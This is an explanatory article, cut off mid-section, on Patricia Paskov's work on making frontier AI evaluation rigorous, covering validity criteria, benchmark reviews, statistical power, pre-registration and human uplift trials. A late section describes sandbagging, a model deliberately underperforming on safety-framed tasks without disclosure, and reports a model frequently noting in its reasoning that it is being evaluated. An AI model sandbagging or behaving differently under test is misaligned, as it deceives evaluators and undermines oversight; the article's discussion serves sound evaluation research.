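# Patricia Paskov on making frontier AI evaluation a rigorous science

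## Who Patricia Paskov is and what a sound AI evaluation must achieve

Patricia Paskov studies how to test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. An economist by training, she did most of this work at RAND, a US nonprofit that does research for policymakers. She now works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank focused on outside audits of AI developers. She wrote nearly all of her papers with various co-authors. Across these papers, she and her co-authors argue that tests used for safety and policy decisions need the study design, reporting and oversight that older sciences have.

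### Career

Paskov earned a bachelor's degree in applied economics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and master's degrees in economics in Barcelona and at the European University Institute. According to her RAND biography, she designed and managed large randomised controlled trials with the World Bank and Innovations for Poverty Action, a nonprofit that tests anti-poverty programmes in the field. In such trials, researchers randomly assign people to receive a programme or go without it, so that they can attribute later differences between the groups to the programme. Her trials covered financial inclusion, mental health, education and local governance. She also built machine learning models at the publisher Condé Nast.

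At RAND she helped launch the work on EU AI policy and specialised in the science of evaluation. She led the Resilience section of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an international review of the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI. As of autumn 2026, according to *Patricia Paskov (Trish)*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, she is AVERI's Director of Standards, remains at RAND as an adjunct, and is a research affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. She is also working on a doctorate in engineering science at Oxford. She probably moved to AVERI in mid-2026, since *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still listed her affiliation as RAND in March. AVERI's co-founder, Miles Brundage, says in *The Launch of AVERI* that it aims to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal".

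### What evaluations are and who acts on them

An evaluation is an empirical assessment of what an AI model or system can do, tends to do, or causes. Three kinds come up throughout Paskov's work.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule, which evaluators can run on many models. It is cheap to repeat and makes models easy to compare. But it usually tests a model without a user or a real-world setting, and Paskov and colleagues consider benchmark scores alone a poor predictor of how a model will affect the world once people use it.

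In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and probe a system for vulnerabilities, for instance by trying to persuade it to give dangerous instructions. If they succeed, they show that the system can be exploited, but not how much more it would help an attacker than a search engine and a textbook, because there is normally no comparison group.

A human uplift study makes that comparison. Researchers give some participants access to an AI system, withhold it from others, and measure the difference in how well the two groups perform a task. The name is slightly misleading, because some of these studies find no improvement.

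The quality of such tests was once mainly a concern for the researchers who ran them, but Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) explained in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* why that had changed. The EU AI Act calls a model that can perform many kinds of task a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, and classes the most capable as "presenting systemic risk". Article 55 requires providers of models in this class to evaluate them. The EU's AI Office had not yet settled its procedures in 2024, but Paskov and her colleagues thought a bad result could plausibly lead it to demand more information or new safety measures, take a model off the market or, in extreme cases, impose a fine.

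Company policies had the same structure. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by their performance on evaluations, and each level required its own safeguards. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also had thresholds. Under any of these policies, a developer may release a model with safeguards that are too weak because a test missed a dangerous ability, or pay for unnecessary safeguards because a test detected an ability the model lacks.

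When the 2024 paper appeared, the EU was the only jurisdiction with the power to mandate such evaluations, and no standards governed how to carry them out. Both statements are now out of date. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) described California and dozens of countries as wanting mandatory AI audits. In July 2026 an international network of government AI institutes finished its first guidance on good practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network, NAAIMES (2026), left red-teaming out of the guidance and referred readers elsewhere for the added difficulties of testing AI agents. Demand for testing is growing faster than agreement on method. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) found Anthropic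 and OpenAI expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remained about the state of the science and the field's independence.

### The criteria for a sound evaluation

The taskforce paper set out four criteria, one of which contains a fifth. It presented the list as a starting point for discussion and did not claim that it was complete.

**Internal validity** is the degree to which a result is true within the test setting and not produced by flaws in the method. Rewording a benchmark's questions or changing its layout can alter the score substantially, in which case the score partly reflects the wording or layout. Results can also vary between runs when the wording stays the same. Paskov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model prompted to reason step by step produced noisy results across ten runs of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A result published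 from only one of those runs would have lacked internal validity. The remedies, familiar from other sciences, are enough questions and runs, a hypothesis test, a random order of questions, and evidence that the test items were not in the model's training data.

**External validity** is the degree to which a result holds for other people, settings and conditions. The paper's example is Meta's safety testing of Llama 3, which measured how often the model complied with requests for harmful content. Meta's evaluation did not account for fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. Anyone able to fine-tune the model can easily remove its habit of refusing, so the measurement may have been accurate for the model as released but a poor guide to the risk. Much of external validity in AI therefore depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and other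 steps that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Testers who elicit weakly can underestimate what the model is able to do.

**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The "construct" is the abstract quality being tested, such as reasoning or harmlessness, which nobody can observe directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that about a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed can fall short on construct validity because they require answers in a particular structured format, which some models have difficulty producing. If a history quiz marks answers wrong for a missing bracket, a model that knows the history but omits the bracket gets a low score because the quiz is measuring formatting.

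**Reproducibility** is the ability to get consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions. If an evaluator publishes a score without the prompts, code or settings, nobody else can repeat the work. But Paskov and colleagues note that published uplift studies often omit key details of their methods because of safety concerns, and a full account of a bioweapons test might itself be hazardous. The taskforce paper therefore called for "secure release" of data and code, and accepted that reproducibility may not suit every type of evaluation, as long as evaluators justify its absence. A reproducible result can still be wrong, since a benchmark with errors in its answer key will return the same wrong score every time.

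**Portability** is how easily different organisations can run and check the same evaluation on their own equipment. If a developer builds a test around its own internal agent software, the result may be valid and the developer may be able to repeat it, but a regulator would have to rebuild the test before checking anything. Portability matters in Europe because the AI Act provides for at least three kinds of evaluator: the provider, the AI Office, and independent experts acting for the Office. In 2024 Paskov and colleagues found only a few tools that helped, including the UK institute's Inspect evaluation software and a common task format from the evaluation nonprofit METR.

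### How the criteria changed between 2024 and 2026

This list differs from an earlier version and has changed again since. An early abstract of *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* named three criteria: robustness, results reproducibility and interoperability. By November 2024, the full paper had four. Portability seems to be a new name for interoperability, but the replacement of "robustness" with internal and external validity was a substantive change. A result can be robust in that it stays the same across many variations of a test, yet still tell us nothing about anything outside the test. With two separate criteria, an evaluator has to address internal and external validity separately.

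Paskov wrote RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), a compilation of practical advice, with Michael Byun, Kevin Wei and Toby Webster. It kept internal validity, external validity and reproducibility but dropped portability, probably because it is meant to help people design and run a given study well, whereas portability depends largely on software that many organisations share.

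Paskov and colleagues made the larger change in 2026, when their paper on uplift studies treated construct validity as a category of its own, alongside internal and external validity. The taskforce paper had included it in external validity. They took the new scheme from a social science tradition that goes back to the psychologist Donald Campbell. They adopted it because many of the difficulties reported in their interviews with researchers who had run uplift studies concerned whether a measure captured what it was supposed to, a question they call "logically prior to" whether the experiment identifies a cause.

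Suppose researchers use a written exam to measure whether a chatbot helps novices do dangerous laboratory work. They assign participants properly and nobody cheats, so the result is internally valid. They get the same effect in three other countries, so it also generalises. But passing a written exam is not the same as handling cells at a bench, and repeating the trial in more countries won't fix that. Someone using the 2024 scheme could mistake this for a question of whether the result holds in other settings, and test more of them. The 2026 scheme separates the two problems, so someone using it would reconsider the exam instead.

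The same paper observes that economists adopted internal and external validity from Campbell's tradition but largely stopped using the term "construct validity", which may explain the earlier arrangement. They seldom need the concept when the outcome is income or school attendance, but it is harder to do without when the outcome is "reasoning" or "ability to cause harm".

The definitions also became narrower. In 2024 internal validity covered any result that was true in its setting, but in 2026 it is the extent to which a study satisfies the assumptions needed to identify a causal effect. The newer definition suits an experiment with two groups better than it suits a benchmark. Campbell's tradition also has a fourth category, statistical conclusion validity, which is whether the data support the statistical inference drawn from them. The authors omitted it because practitioners raised other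 problems. That is reasonable for a study of what practitioners report, but the newer scheme has no obvious place for noisy scores and small samples, which the taskforce paper had put under internal validity, and it needs one, at least for benchmarks.

### The state of practice: a review of 445 benchmarks

The Oxford-led review by Bean and colleagues is the best outside evidence of how far ordinary practice falls short of these criteria. They began with 46,114 articles from three leading machine learning conferences (2018 to 2024) and three leading language processing conferences (2020 to 2024). A keyword search for language model benchmarks narrowed these to 2,189, and a small language model then screened out all but 522. Finally, 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445.

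The reviewers broke each benchmark into four parts: the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim drawn from the score. Construct validity can fail at any step from one part to the next. The problems often began with the phenomenon. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with "harmlessness" a typical example.

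The review found that 12.3% of benchmarks used only readily available datasets, and another 27.0% used them in part. AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators, is the review's example of why this is a problem. Its question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is poor evidence of how well it would handle harder numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

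Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For example, if a model gets 60% of 200 questions right, and each question counts as an independent draw, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 53% to 67%. A ranking without error bars would put a rival that scored 65% on the same questions clearly ahead, even though it may be no better.

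Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and nearly all had some weakness. A benchmark with weaknesses can still be useful. The reviewers judged GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school math word problems, generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics. But they noted that models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into training data. They were also wary of readers treating a score on "math problems" as a score for logical reasoning, which is a problem with the claim more than with the test.

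The percentages are somewhat uncertain. When a second reviewer read a sample of 46 papers, agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Reviewers can more easily disagree about whether a definition is "contested" than about whether a paper uses statistical tests, so the 16.0% figure for statistical tests is probably among the more reliable ones. The review also stops at 2024 and covers only benchmarks from academic conferences. It excludes benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review, as well as red-teaming and uplift studies, so it doesn't directly measure the quality of the tests behind the companies' own safety thresholds.

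## Planning, running and reporting an evaluation

In RAND's 2025 suggestions, Paskov and her co-authors sorted their advice into four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. They wrote for companies with testing duties under the EU AI Act, outside evaluators, academic researchers, and policymakers who have to judge the rigour of someone else's test. Six months earlier, the taskforce paper had listed many specific practices by criterion, but most belong clearly to one stage. The order of the stages matters because evaluators can seldom repair an early mistake later. For example, no analysis will make up for a test with too few questions.

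### Design: the target and the number of questions

At the design stage, evaluators decide which risk or ability to measure and which tasks will stand in for it. Paskov and colleagues recommend defining the risk clearly and involving people who know the field, so that the tasks are a reasonable proxy for the real activity. This protects external and construct validity. Design mistakes rarely show up in the scores, so someone has to compare the test with the real activity to notice them, as with the written exam that stood in for laboratory work.

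Evaluators also decide how many questions to ask, which protects internal validity. Suppose model A answers 70% of 200 independent questions correctly and model B answers 75%. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.045

or about 4.5 percentage points. The 5-point gap is only 1.1 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +14 points. Model B may be better, but the gap could also be noise.

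To find out how many questions would be enough, the evaluator needs a power calculation. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. To detect a true difference of 5 points at the 5% significance level, the number of questions per model is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

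The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, measured in standard errors, and the 0.84 is the extra distance that gives an 80% chance of crossing it. With only 200 questions, that chance is about 20%.

Paskov and colleagues warn that low power can hide a real ability or exaggerate an apparent one. In this example, the evaluator would miss the difference about four times in five. With 200 questions, a gap has to reach about 8.7 points to count as significant, so any significant result in B's favour would overstate the true difference by nearly 4 points or more. In safety testing, missed abilities are usually the greater worry. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%.

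The figure of 1,250 assumes that each model answers its own sample of questions. Evaluators usually give both models the same questions. Because the same questions tend to be hard for both, an unusually difficult set lowers both scores and has much less effect on the difference between them. Suppose B alone is right on 10% of the questions, A alone is right on 5%, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. The variance of the difference per question is then 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475, compared with 0.3975 for independent samples, so about 460 questions are enough. Pairing would save nothing if the models' successes were unrelated, and it would require more questions if each model were strong where the other was weak.

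These formulas also assume that the questions are independent. If the 200 questions come in 40 groups of five, with each group about a single passage of text, a model that misreads a passage may get all five wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 within groups, the 200 questions provide only as much information as about 91 independent ones. NIST, the US standards agency, announced guidance on statistical models for benchmark results in *New Report*, so official bodies are starting to address such problems.

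### Implementation: wording, order and leaked questions

At the implementation stage, evaluators write the questions and the scoring code. A change of wording or layout can move a score substantially, so using only one version of each question is risky. An evaluator can write several versions and report how much the score varies between them. If two models change order when the wording changes, the benchmark doesn't support ranking one above the other.

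Question order can cause a similar problem. When a model is given several questions in one conversation, its earlier answers can influence later ones. If the hard questions all come last, the evaluator can't tell whether the model did worse because the questions were hard or because the conversation was long. Paskov and colleagues recommend a random order for reasons like this.

Evaluators also need to consider scoring rules, and *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes the treatment of refusals and malformed answers in its reporting checklist. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 chemistry questions and answers 60 correctly. Its score is 60% if refusals count as wrong answers and 75% if the evaluator leaves them out. The right choice depends on whether the test is meant to measure the model's chemistry knowledge or the help it gives users, so it is partly a matter of construct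 validity.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. It threatens internal validity and usually shows up as higher scores on published questions than on new ones, as with GSM8K. The taskforce paper calls for evidence that contamination has not happened and assurance that developers have not used the test data or methods to build the model. Evaluators can keep some questions private, but outsiders then cannot check them, which makes the evaluation less reproducible. Evaluators can also put a canary, a unique string of characters, in the published files. Developers can use it to filter the files out of training data, and a model that can recite the string has probably been trained on them. Leaks become more likely with time, so a benchmark that was uncontaminated for one model may be contaminated for the next.

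### Execution: elicitation and repeated runs

Paskov and colleagues recommend strong elicitation to protect external validity. This can include prompting, fine-tuning, attacks that exploit access to the model's internals, and scaffolding (software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps). Under-elicitation is hard to detect from the test itself, but one warning sign is a score that keeps rising as the testers put in more work.

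Elicitation requires cooperation from the developer. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists what the UK government's institute wants from companies: the ability to switch safeguards on and off, access to fine-tuning, enough time, and regular discussions with the staff who know the model best. When Paskov and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, no protocol governed how evaluators should use or document elicitation methods. NAAIMES now covers elicitation experiments in its guidance.

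If testers try 30 prompts on the same questions during elicitation and report the best result, some of the gain will be luck. They can avoid this by using one set of questions to choose the prompt and another to measure the score. Reuel and colleagues' checklist includes this separation.

Repeated runs reduce a different source of error, the randomness in a model's answers. They are worth doing, but they can't replace a larger set of questions. Suppose a model always gets 60% of the questions right and 20% wrong, and its answers to the remaining 20% are effectively coin flips, for an average score of 70%. With one run of 200 questions, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points. Ten runs on the same questions reduce it only to about 2.9, because most of the uncertainty comes from which 200 questions the evaluator chose. Repeated runs help much more if the evaluator cares only about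 those particular questions, as when checking whether someone else can reproduce a published score.

### Documentation: code and settings

The main reason to document an evaluation is to make it reproducible. The taskforce paper recommends documenting the evaluation code, the input data, the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), the hardware and software, the elicitation methods and the statistical analysis. If a random step can't be repeated exactly, the evaluator should keep its output. For red-teaming, Paskov and colleagues also recommend recording how the evaluators recruited and vetted experts, how much access the experts had to the model, and for how long.

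Few public results come close to this. Reuel and colleagues built a tool that gathers published evaluation results and applied it to about 102,000 of them, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked for a minimal set of settings, chiefly the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of its output. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. These omissions matter because a tight length limit, for instance, can cut a model off before it reaches an answer. Where developers and outside evaluators had both reported on the same model and benchmark, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outside evaluators supplied 16.6% on average.

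When two organisations report different scores, missing settings often leave readers unable to find out why. In 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported a result, 51.9% of the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. Some of these differences may be noise, since the 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error, and the tool may have missed settings that a developer published elsewhere. These caveats are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 96.5%.

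### Pre-registration and the PREP-Eval protocol

An evaluator can document one result perfectly and still leave out less flattering ones. If someone makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%. A reader who sees only that comparison can't know about the other 19.

Pre-registration is a defence against this. Before collecting data, researchers write down their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan and upload them to a repository that records the date. Most jurisdictions require something similar for clinical trials, and many psychology journals and funders encourage it. RAND's 2025 suggestions call pre-registration a gold standard at the design stage, according to Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, but neither RAND's document nor similar ones give much detail on how to do it. PREP-Eval,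 which has Paskov among its ten authors, is a protocol that supplies the detail. It has six phases:

1. **Goals and objectives.** The team states why it is running the evaluation and what it will measure. Carro and colleagues keep these apart because many evaluators choose a measure without saying what decision it is for.
2. **Evaluation design.** The team chooses its methods, justifies them, and specifies the analysis.
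3. **Project plan.** It writes a plan and timetable, then pre-registers everything so far.
4. **Data collection.** It runs a pilot, fixes any problems, and gathers the full data.
5. **Data analysis.** It carries out the planned analysis, quantifies the uncertainty and looks into unusual results.
6. **Conclusions and review.** It writes the final report and completes the registration by explaining every departure from the plan.

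A team can depart from its registered plan. If a pilot shows that the scoring program rejects correct answers that include a unit, such as "5 km" where it expects "5", the team can fix the program and record the change. Readers can then distinguish this fix from a change someone made after seeing that the preferred model had lost. The registration can also be private, or shared only with a review board or another trusted party, which matters for tests with hazardous content.

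The protocol also changes the aim of red-teaming, which Carro and colleagues think should be to estimate risk from the likelihood and impact of the problems found, not just to find as many as possible. This would make the results more useful for deciding whether to release a model, although likelihood is hard to estimate when testers are deliberately searching for failures.

There is little evidence yet on how well PREP-Eval works. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a web summary of the protocol, lists six example uses, including red-teaming GPT-3 and choosing between two face recognition systems. In the full paper, five of the examples are existing studies that were fitted into the format afterwards, and the sixth is hypothetical. They are evidence that the format can describe very different evaluations, but testing whether it improves them would require using it before the data are collected. The case for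 pre-registration therefore rests mainly on evidence from other sciences, where it tends to reduce false positives.

Preregistration may also be easier to cheat on in AI than in clinical trials. Carro and colleagues worry about covert "post-registration", in which someone finishes a study and then registers it as if it were still a plan. A clinical trial is hard to run in secret, but a team can often run a benchmark privately in an afternoon. They propose that reviewers or auditors give feedback on the registered plan. If the reviewers can require changes, a team that has already collected its data will have trouble making them.

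### Where the guidance agrees and disagrees

Reuel and colleagues built their checklist by reviewing advice others had published. They started with 748 candidate papers, kept 52 from 2020 to 2025, and extracted 730 recommendations, warnings and requirements. Two reviewers classified each item independently and agreed closely.

Reporting and transparency came up most often, in 44% of the items, followed by test design in 26%. Only 2% dealt with the tools and logging used to run an evaluation. Just seven items had prompting and elicitation as their main theme, which is surprisingly few given how much elicitation can change a result. Reuel and colleagues infer that people in the field see poor disclosure as a bigger weakness than poor practice. But the counts measure what people write about, and it is easier to write general advice about disclosure than about how to elicit a particular model's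 best performance.

The reviewers deliberately left conflicting recommendations unresolved. Part of the conflict arises because some papers use "evaluation" to mean a narrow measurement of performance, while others mean a full assessment of risks to society. The recommendations also conflict over whether to standardize methods or adapt them to the case. Giving every model the same prompt makes the comparison easy to interpret, but the prompt may suit one model better than another. Testers who tailor the prompts come closer to measuring each model's full ability, but the scores then depend partly on how much work went into each model's prompts. The third conflict is between thorough procedures and ones that people can realistically carry out.

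Frameworks also vary in coverage. Reuel and colleagues compared seven of them on eleven topics, and RAND's 2025 suggestions covered the most, nine fully and two in part. The two were an evaluation's goals and context, and its maintenance and retirement. Only one of the seven frameworks fully covered maintenance and retirement, although contamination makes them a practical problem for any popular benchmark. The team is now using the combined list in a Delphi process, a series of structured surveys used to seek agreement among experts.

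### The cost of rigour

One objection to this advice is its cost. An evaluator who asks 1,250 questions in three wordings, with ten runs of each, needs 37,500 answers per model. That may be affordable for short questions, but not when each task takes an AI agent several hours or needs an expert to grade it. Heavy requirements would also burden smaller companies most.

Carlos Mougán, one of Paskov's co-authors on PREP-Eval, has taken up the legal side of this objection. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock et al., 2026) starts from the binding principle of EU law that a measure must be proportionate. To be proportionate, a measure must be suitable, meaning that it is at least minimally effective in serving a legitimate aim; necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work equally well; and balanced, meaning that its burden does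 not clearly outweigh its benefit.

This gives regulators a reason to reject weak tests as well as excessive ones. A cheap benchmark that can't detect the relevant ability isn't suitable. In the example of the two models, a demand for 1,250 separate questions per model would probably fail the test of necessity, because 460 shared questions give the same power. Balance is harder to judge, because a regulator has to weigh the burden against the value of information that nobody has yet. A costly trial is easier to justify for a model with new abilities than for one that is plainly weaker than those already on sale. Mougán and colleagues say that regulators have little guidance on such trade-offs and that researchers should develop methods for making them.

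Limited resources are a poor excuse for some of the failures, however, since publishing a temperature setting takes almost no effort. Paperwork is a more reasonable complaint. Reuel and colleagues note that developers have often failed to adopt documentation schemes that required filling in new forms, and for this reason built a tool that extracts most of its information automatically.

### When a model's effort depends on the framing

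Even a careful test can give misleading results if the model deliberately underperforms on some tasks, which is known as sandbagging. For example, a model might complete fewer coding tasks when testers describe the work as safety research than when they describe the same work as product development, without disclosing that it is holding back. Reuel and colleagues want evaluators to report how they detect or deter sandbagging.

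Sandbagging mainly threatens construct validity, because a test meant to measure a model's ability will partly measure its willingness to perform. Extra questions or runs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error. Ordinary elicitation may not help either if testers keep the same framing throughout. One remedy is to present the same task under several framings, though this will only reveal performance gaps between the framings testers think to try.

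The problem is harder when the model reacts to the test itself. The news outlet Transformer reported that mentions of being evaluated were far more common in the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model than in that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, thought this seriously limited the value of its own tests. This threatens external validity, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Testers can't simply compare two framings, since the model may recognise both as tests.

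## Comparing AI with people and measuring its effect on them

A benchmark score of 60% means little on its own, so evaluators often compare AI models with people. They can give people and a model the same test to see which does better, or run an uplift study to see whether access to the model improves people's work.

Comparing a model with people and measuring its effect on them can give different results. A model might beat virologists on written questions about failed experiments but be little help to a novice who can't describe what went wrong. Another model might score well below the virologists and still help novices a lot, because they know so little.

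### Baselines and control conditions

Researchers often use "baseline" for the reference point in both kinds of comparison. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the May version of their interview study, uses the term more strictly and distinguishes it from a control condition, which is what the comparison group in one experiment is allowed to use. A baseline is a reference point for judging the size of an effect across studies or over time. A human baseline is based on what people can currently do or how they currently work.

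Suppose a trial gives one group a chatbot and the other a search engine with no AI features, and the chatbot group does 20 points better. The search engine is the control condition. A regulator may also want to compare the chatbot group with practising professionals who took no part in the trial, and the professionals' performance would be a human baseline. This usage is not yet settled, even among its proponents. The script for the team's 2025 interviews defined uplift "relative to a baseline".

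### Does the AI outperform people?

In a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kevin Wei, Paskov and colleagues called for more rigour and transparency in human baselines, which are used to compare AI with people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites the paper repeatedly, for instance when discussing developers who claim that a model scores "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were.

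STREAM is a standard for what developers should disclose about benchmark tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. It covers only the reporting, so a developer can meet all 28 criteria with a poor test, as long as the report lets readers see that the test is poor.

Under STREAM, a developer that uses a human baseline should report how many people took the test, their qualifications and how it recruited them. Calling them "experts" is too vague, since someone with a doctorate in chemistry may know little about viruses. The developer should also report the human results with a measure of uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 72%. A model that scored 68% would be above the experts' average, but readers couldn't conclude that it was better than such experts in general.

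The report should also describe how the human test differed from the AI test. If each expert answers only questions in their own specialty while the model answers everything, the experts' average will be too high for a fair comparison. But experts who have too little time, no reference works and no reason to try hard will score too low, and the model will look more dangerous than it is. STREAM therefore covers the time allowed, the resources available and the participants' incentives.

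Some tests lack a human baseline for good reason. The task may be illegal or unsafe for people to carry out, experts may cost too much, or earlier models may have far outscored humans. The developer should then explain the omission and offer another reference point, such as a threshold agreed by a panel of experts. McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying on comparisons with other models, because the reference point rises with each new model and can hide a worrying level of ability.

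Three members of the STREAM team, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), later applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* At least one report fully or partly met each of 16 criteria, and none met the other seven. The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published sources, which was more informative than showing an improvement on the previous Gemini. The result was also more worrying, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

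Reed and colleagues acknowledge that one of the added comparisons gave the experts and Gemini different tasks. On a virology test, the experts had to find every correct answer to a question, while Gemini had to pick only one, which is easier. The format can change the conclusion. OpenAI's o3 and its earlier o1 both scored 59% on the easier version, but on the harder version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

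The review is small, and its reviewers judged reports against a standard they had helped write, although they invited the companies to dispute their assessments. They also chose some of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, so typical practice at the time was probably worse.

### Do people do better with AI?

Even a well-reported baseline can't show how much a model would help someone who uses it. Measuring that takes an uplift study. Published accounts of these studies seldom describe what went wrong, so Paskov and colleagues asked the people who run them, approaching 53 experts and interviewing 16 in July and August 2025. RAND first released the results in March 2026 as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), in a series that does not require peer review.

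The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised. Six focused on biology, and seven dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. The median study had 110 participants, the smallest fewer than 20 and the largest nearly 5,000. The team sorted the problems into nine challenges and judged how specific each is to large language models.

| Challenge | Validity at risk | How specific to language models |
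|---|---|---|
| Models that change during a study | Construct, internal | New |
| Choosing a control condition | Construct | Known, but the usual remedies fall short |
| Uneven and growing skill with AI | Internal, external | Known, but the usual remedies fall short |
| Control groups exposed to AI | Internal | Known, but the usual remedies fall short |
| Participants' expectations of AI | Internal, external | Known, but the usual remedies fall short |
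| Tasks that cover only some routes to a goal | Construct | Familiar, and the usual remedies mostly work |
| Recruiting the right people | External | Familiar, and the usual remedies mostly work |
| Reporting under secrecy | External | Familiar, and the usual remedies mostly work |
| Applying results to other models and later dates | External | Familiar, and the usual remedies mostly work |

### Control groups that use AI

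Researchers have to decide what the control group may use. In the studies the interviewees described, the options ranged from a basic internet search to help from human experts. Some researchers try to limit the control group to the online resources of 2023, but McCaslin and colleagues point out that search engines now have AI built in and return some pages written by AI.

Different control conditions can give different answers that are all correct. Suppose 30% of people succeed at a task without AI, 45% with existing public models and 50% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points compared with no AI, but 5 points compared with what people already have. The 5-point figure is more relevant to deciding whether to release the new model, and the 20-point figure to preparing for the effects of AI in general. If researchers compare each model only with the one before, many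 small gains can add up to a large change that no single study measures. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem.

Participants may also break the rules. Patients in the control group of a drug trial usually can't obtain the drug, but anyone in an AI study can open a chatbot at home. Take a study of the median size, with 55 people in each group, in which 30% succeed without AI and 50% succeed with it. The standard error of the difference is

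√(0.30 × 0.70 / 55 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 55) ≈ 0.091

The 20-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the treatment group, the control group's success rate rises to 35% and the gap falls to 15 points, or about 1.6 standard errors. The difference is no longer significant, although the model is just as helpful.

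In a safety test, this error makes a dangerous model look harmless. Readers can partly guard against it by checking the confidence interval, which runs from about −3 to +33 points and is therefore compatible with either no uplift or a very large one.

To prevent or detect cheating, the interviewees suggested that researchers monitor devices, block AI websites, hand out restricted laptops or keep the groups apart. After the study, researchers can also let participants admit to using AI without penalty. Bonuses for good performance help to imitate a real attacker's motivation, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

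Excluding the people who confess can introduce a new bias, since they may be more determined or more capable than the rest. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recommend an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as originally assigned. A secondary analysis then estimates the effect on people who follow their assignment. In the example, dividing the 15-point gap by 0.75, the difference between the groups' rates of AI use, recovers the true effect of 20 points. But the standard error grows in the same proportion, to about 12 points, so the result is still only 1.6 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the study would need about 90 people per group without cheating and about 166 with it.

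AI can also reach the control group indirectly, for instance when classmates share what they learned from a chatbot. Researchers can reduce this by assigning whole classes or teams to one condition, but this usually makes the results less precise for the same number of people.

### Models that change during a study

A developer can change a chatbot overnight without telling anyone, whereas a drug keeps the same formula throughout a trial. One interviewee's team was planning an experiment when a model began to refuse more requests, though its name had not changed. The team no longer had access to the earlier version. Changes to the safety filters, the tools or the developer's hidden instructions can have similar effects even if the model itself stays the same.

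If an update reaches some participants before others, people in the same group receive different treatments, which threatens internal validity. If it reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups may still be fair, but the result combines the effects of two versions of the model. Suppose an update halfway through a study makes the model refuse more often, and the uplift falls from 30 points to 10. The measured uplift would be 20 points, which is wrong for both versions.

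Researchers would have trouble detecting this from their data, so they need to know when the model changed. With 55 people in each group, half tested before the update and half after, the 20-point difference between the two periods is only about 1.1 standard errors.

The best remedy depends on developers, who can keep a fixed version of a model available for the length of a study, label every version and configuration, and provide sensitive models through a secure research environment. Shorter studies also reduce the risk, but they can't measure what people learn over weeks or months. Even with a fixed version, the result of a long trial may be out of date by the end because the developer has replaced the model with a better one.

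### Users who become more skilled

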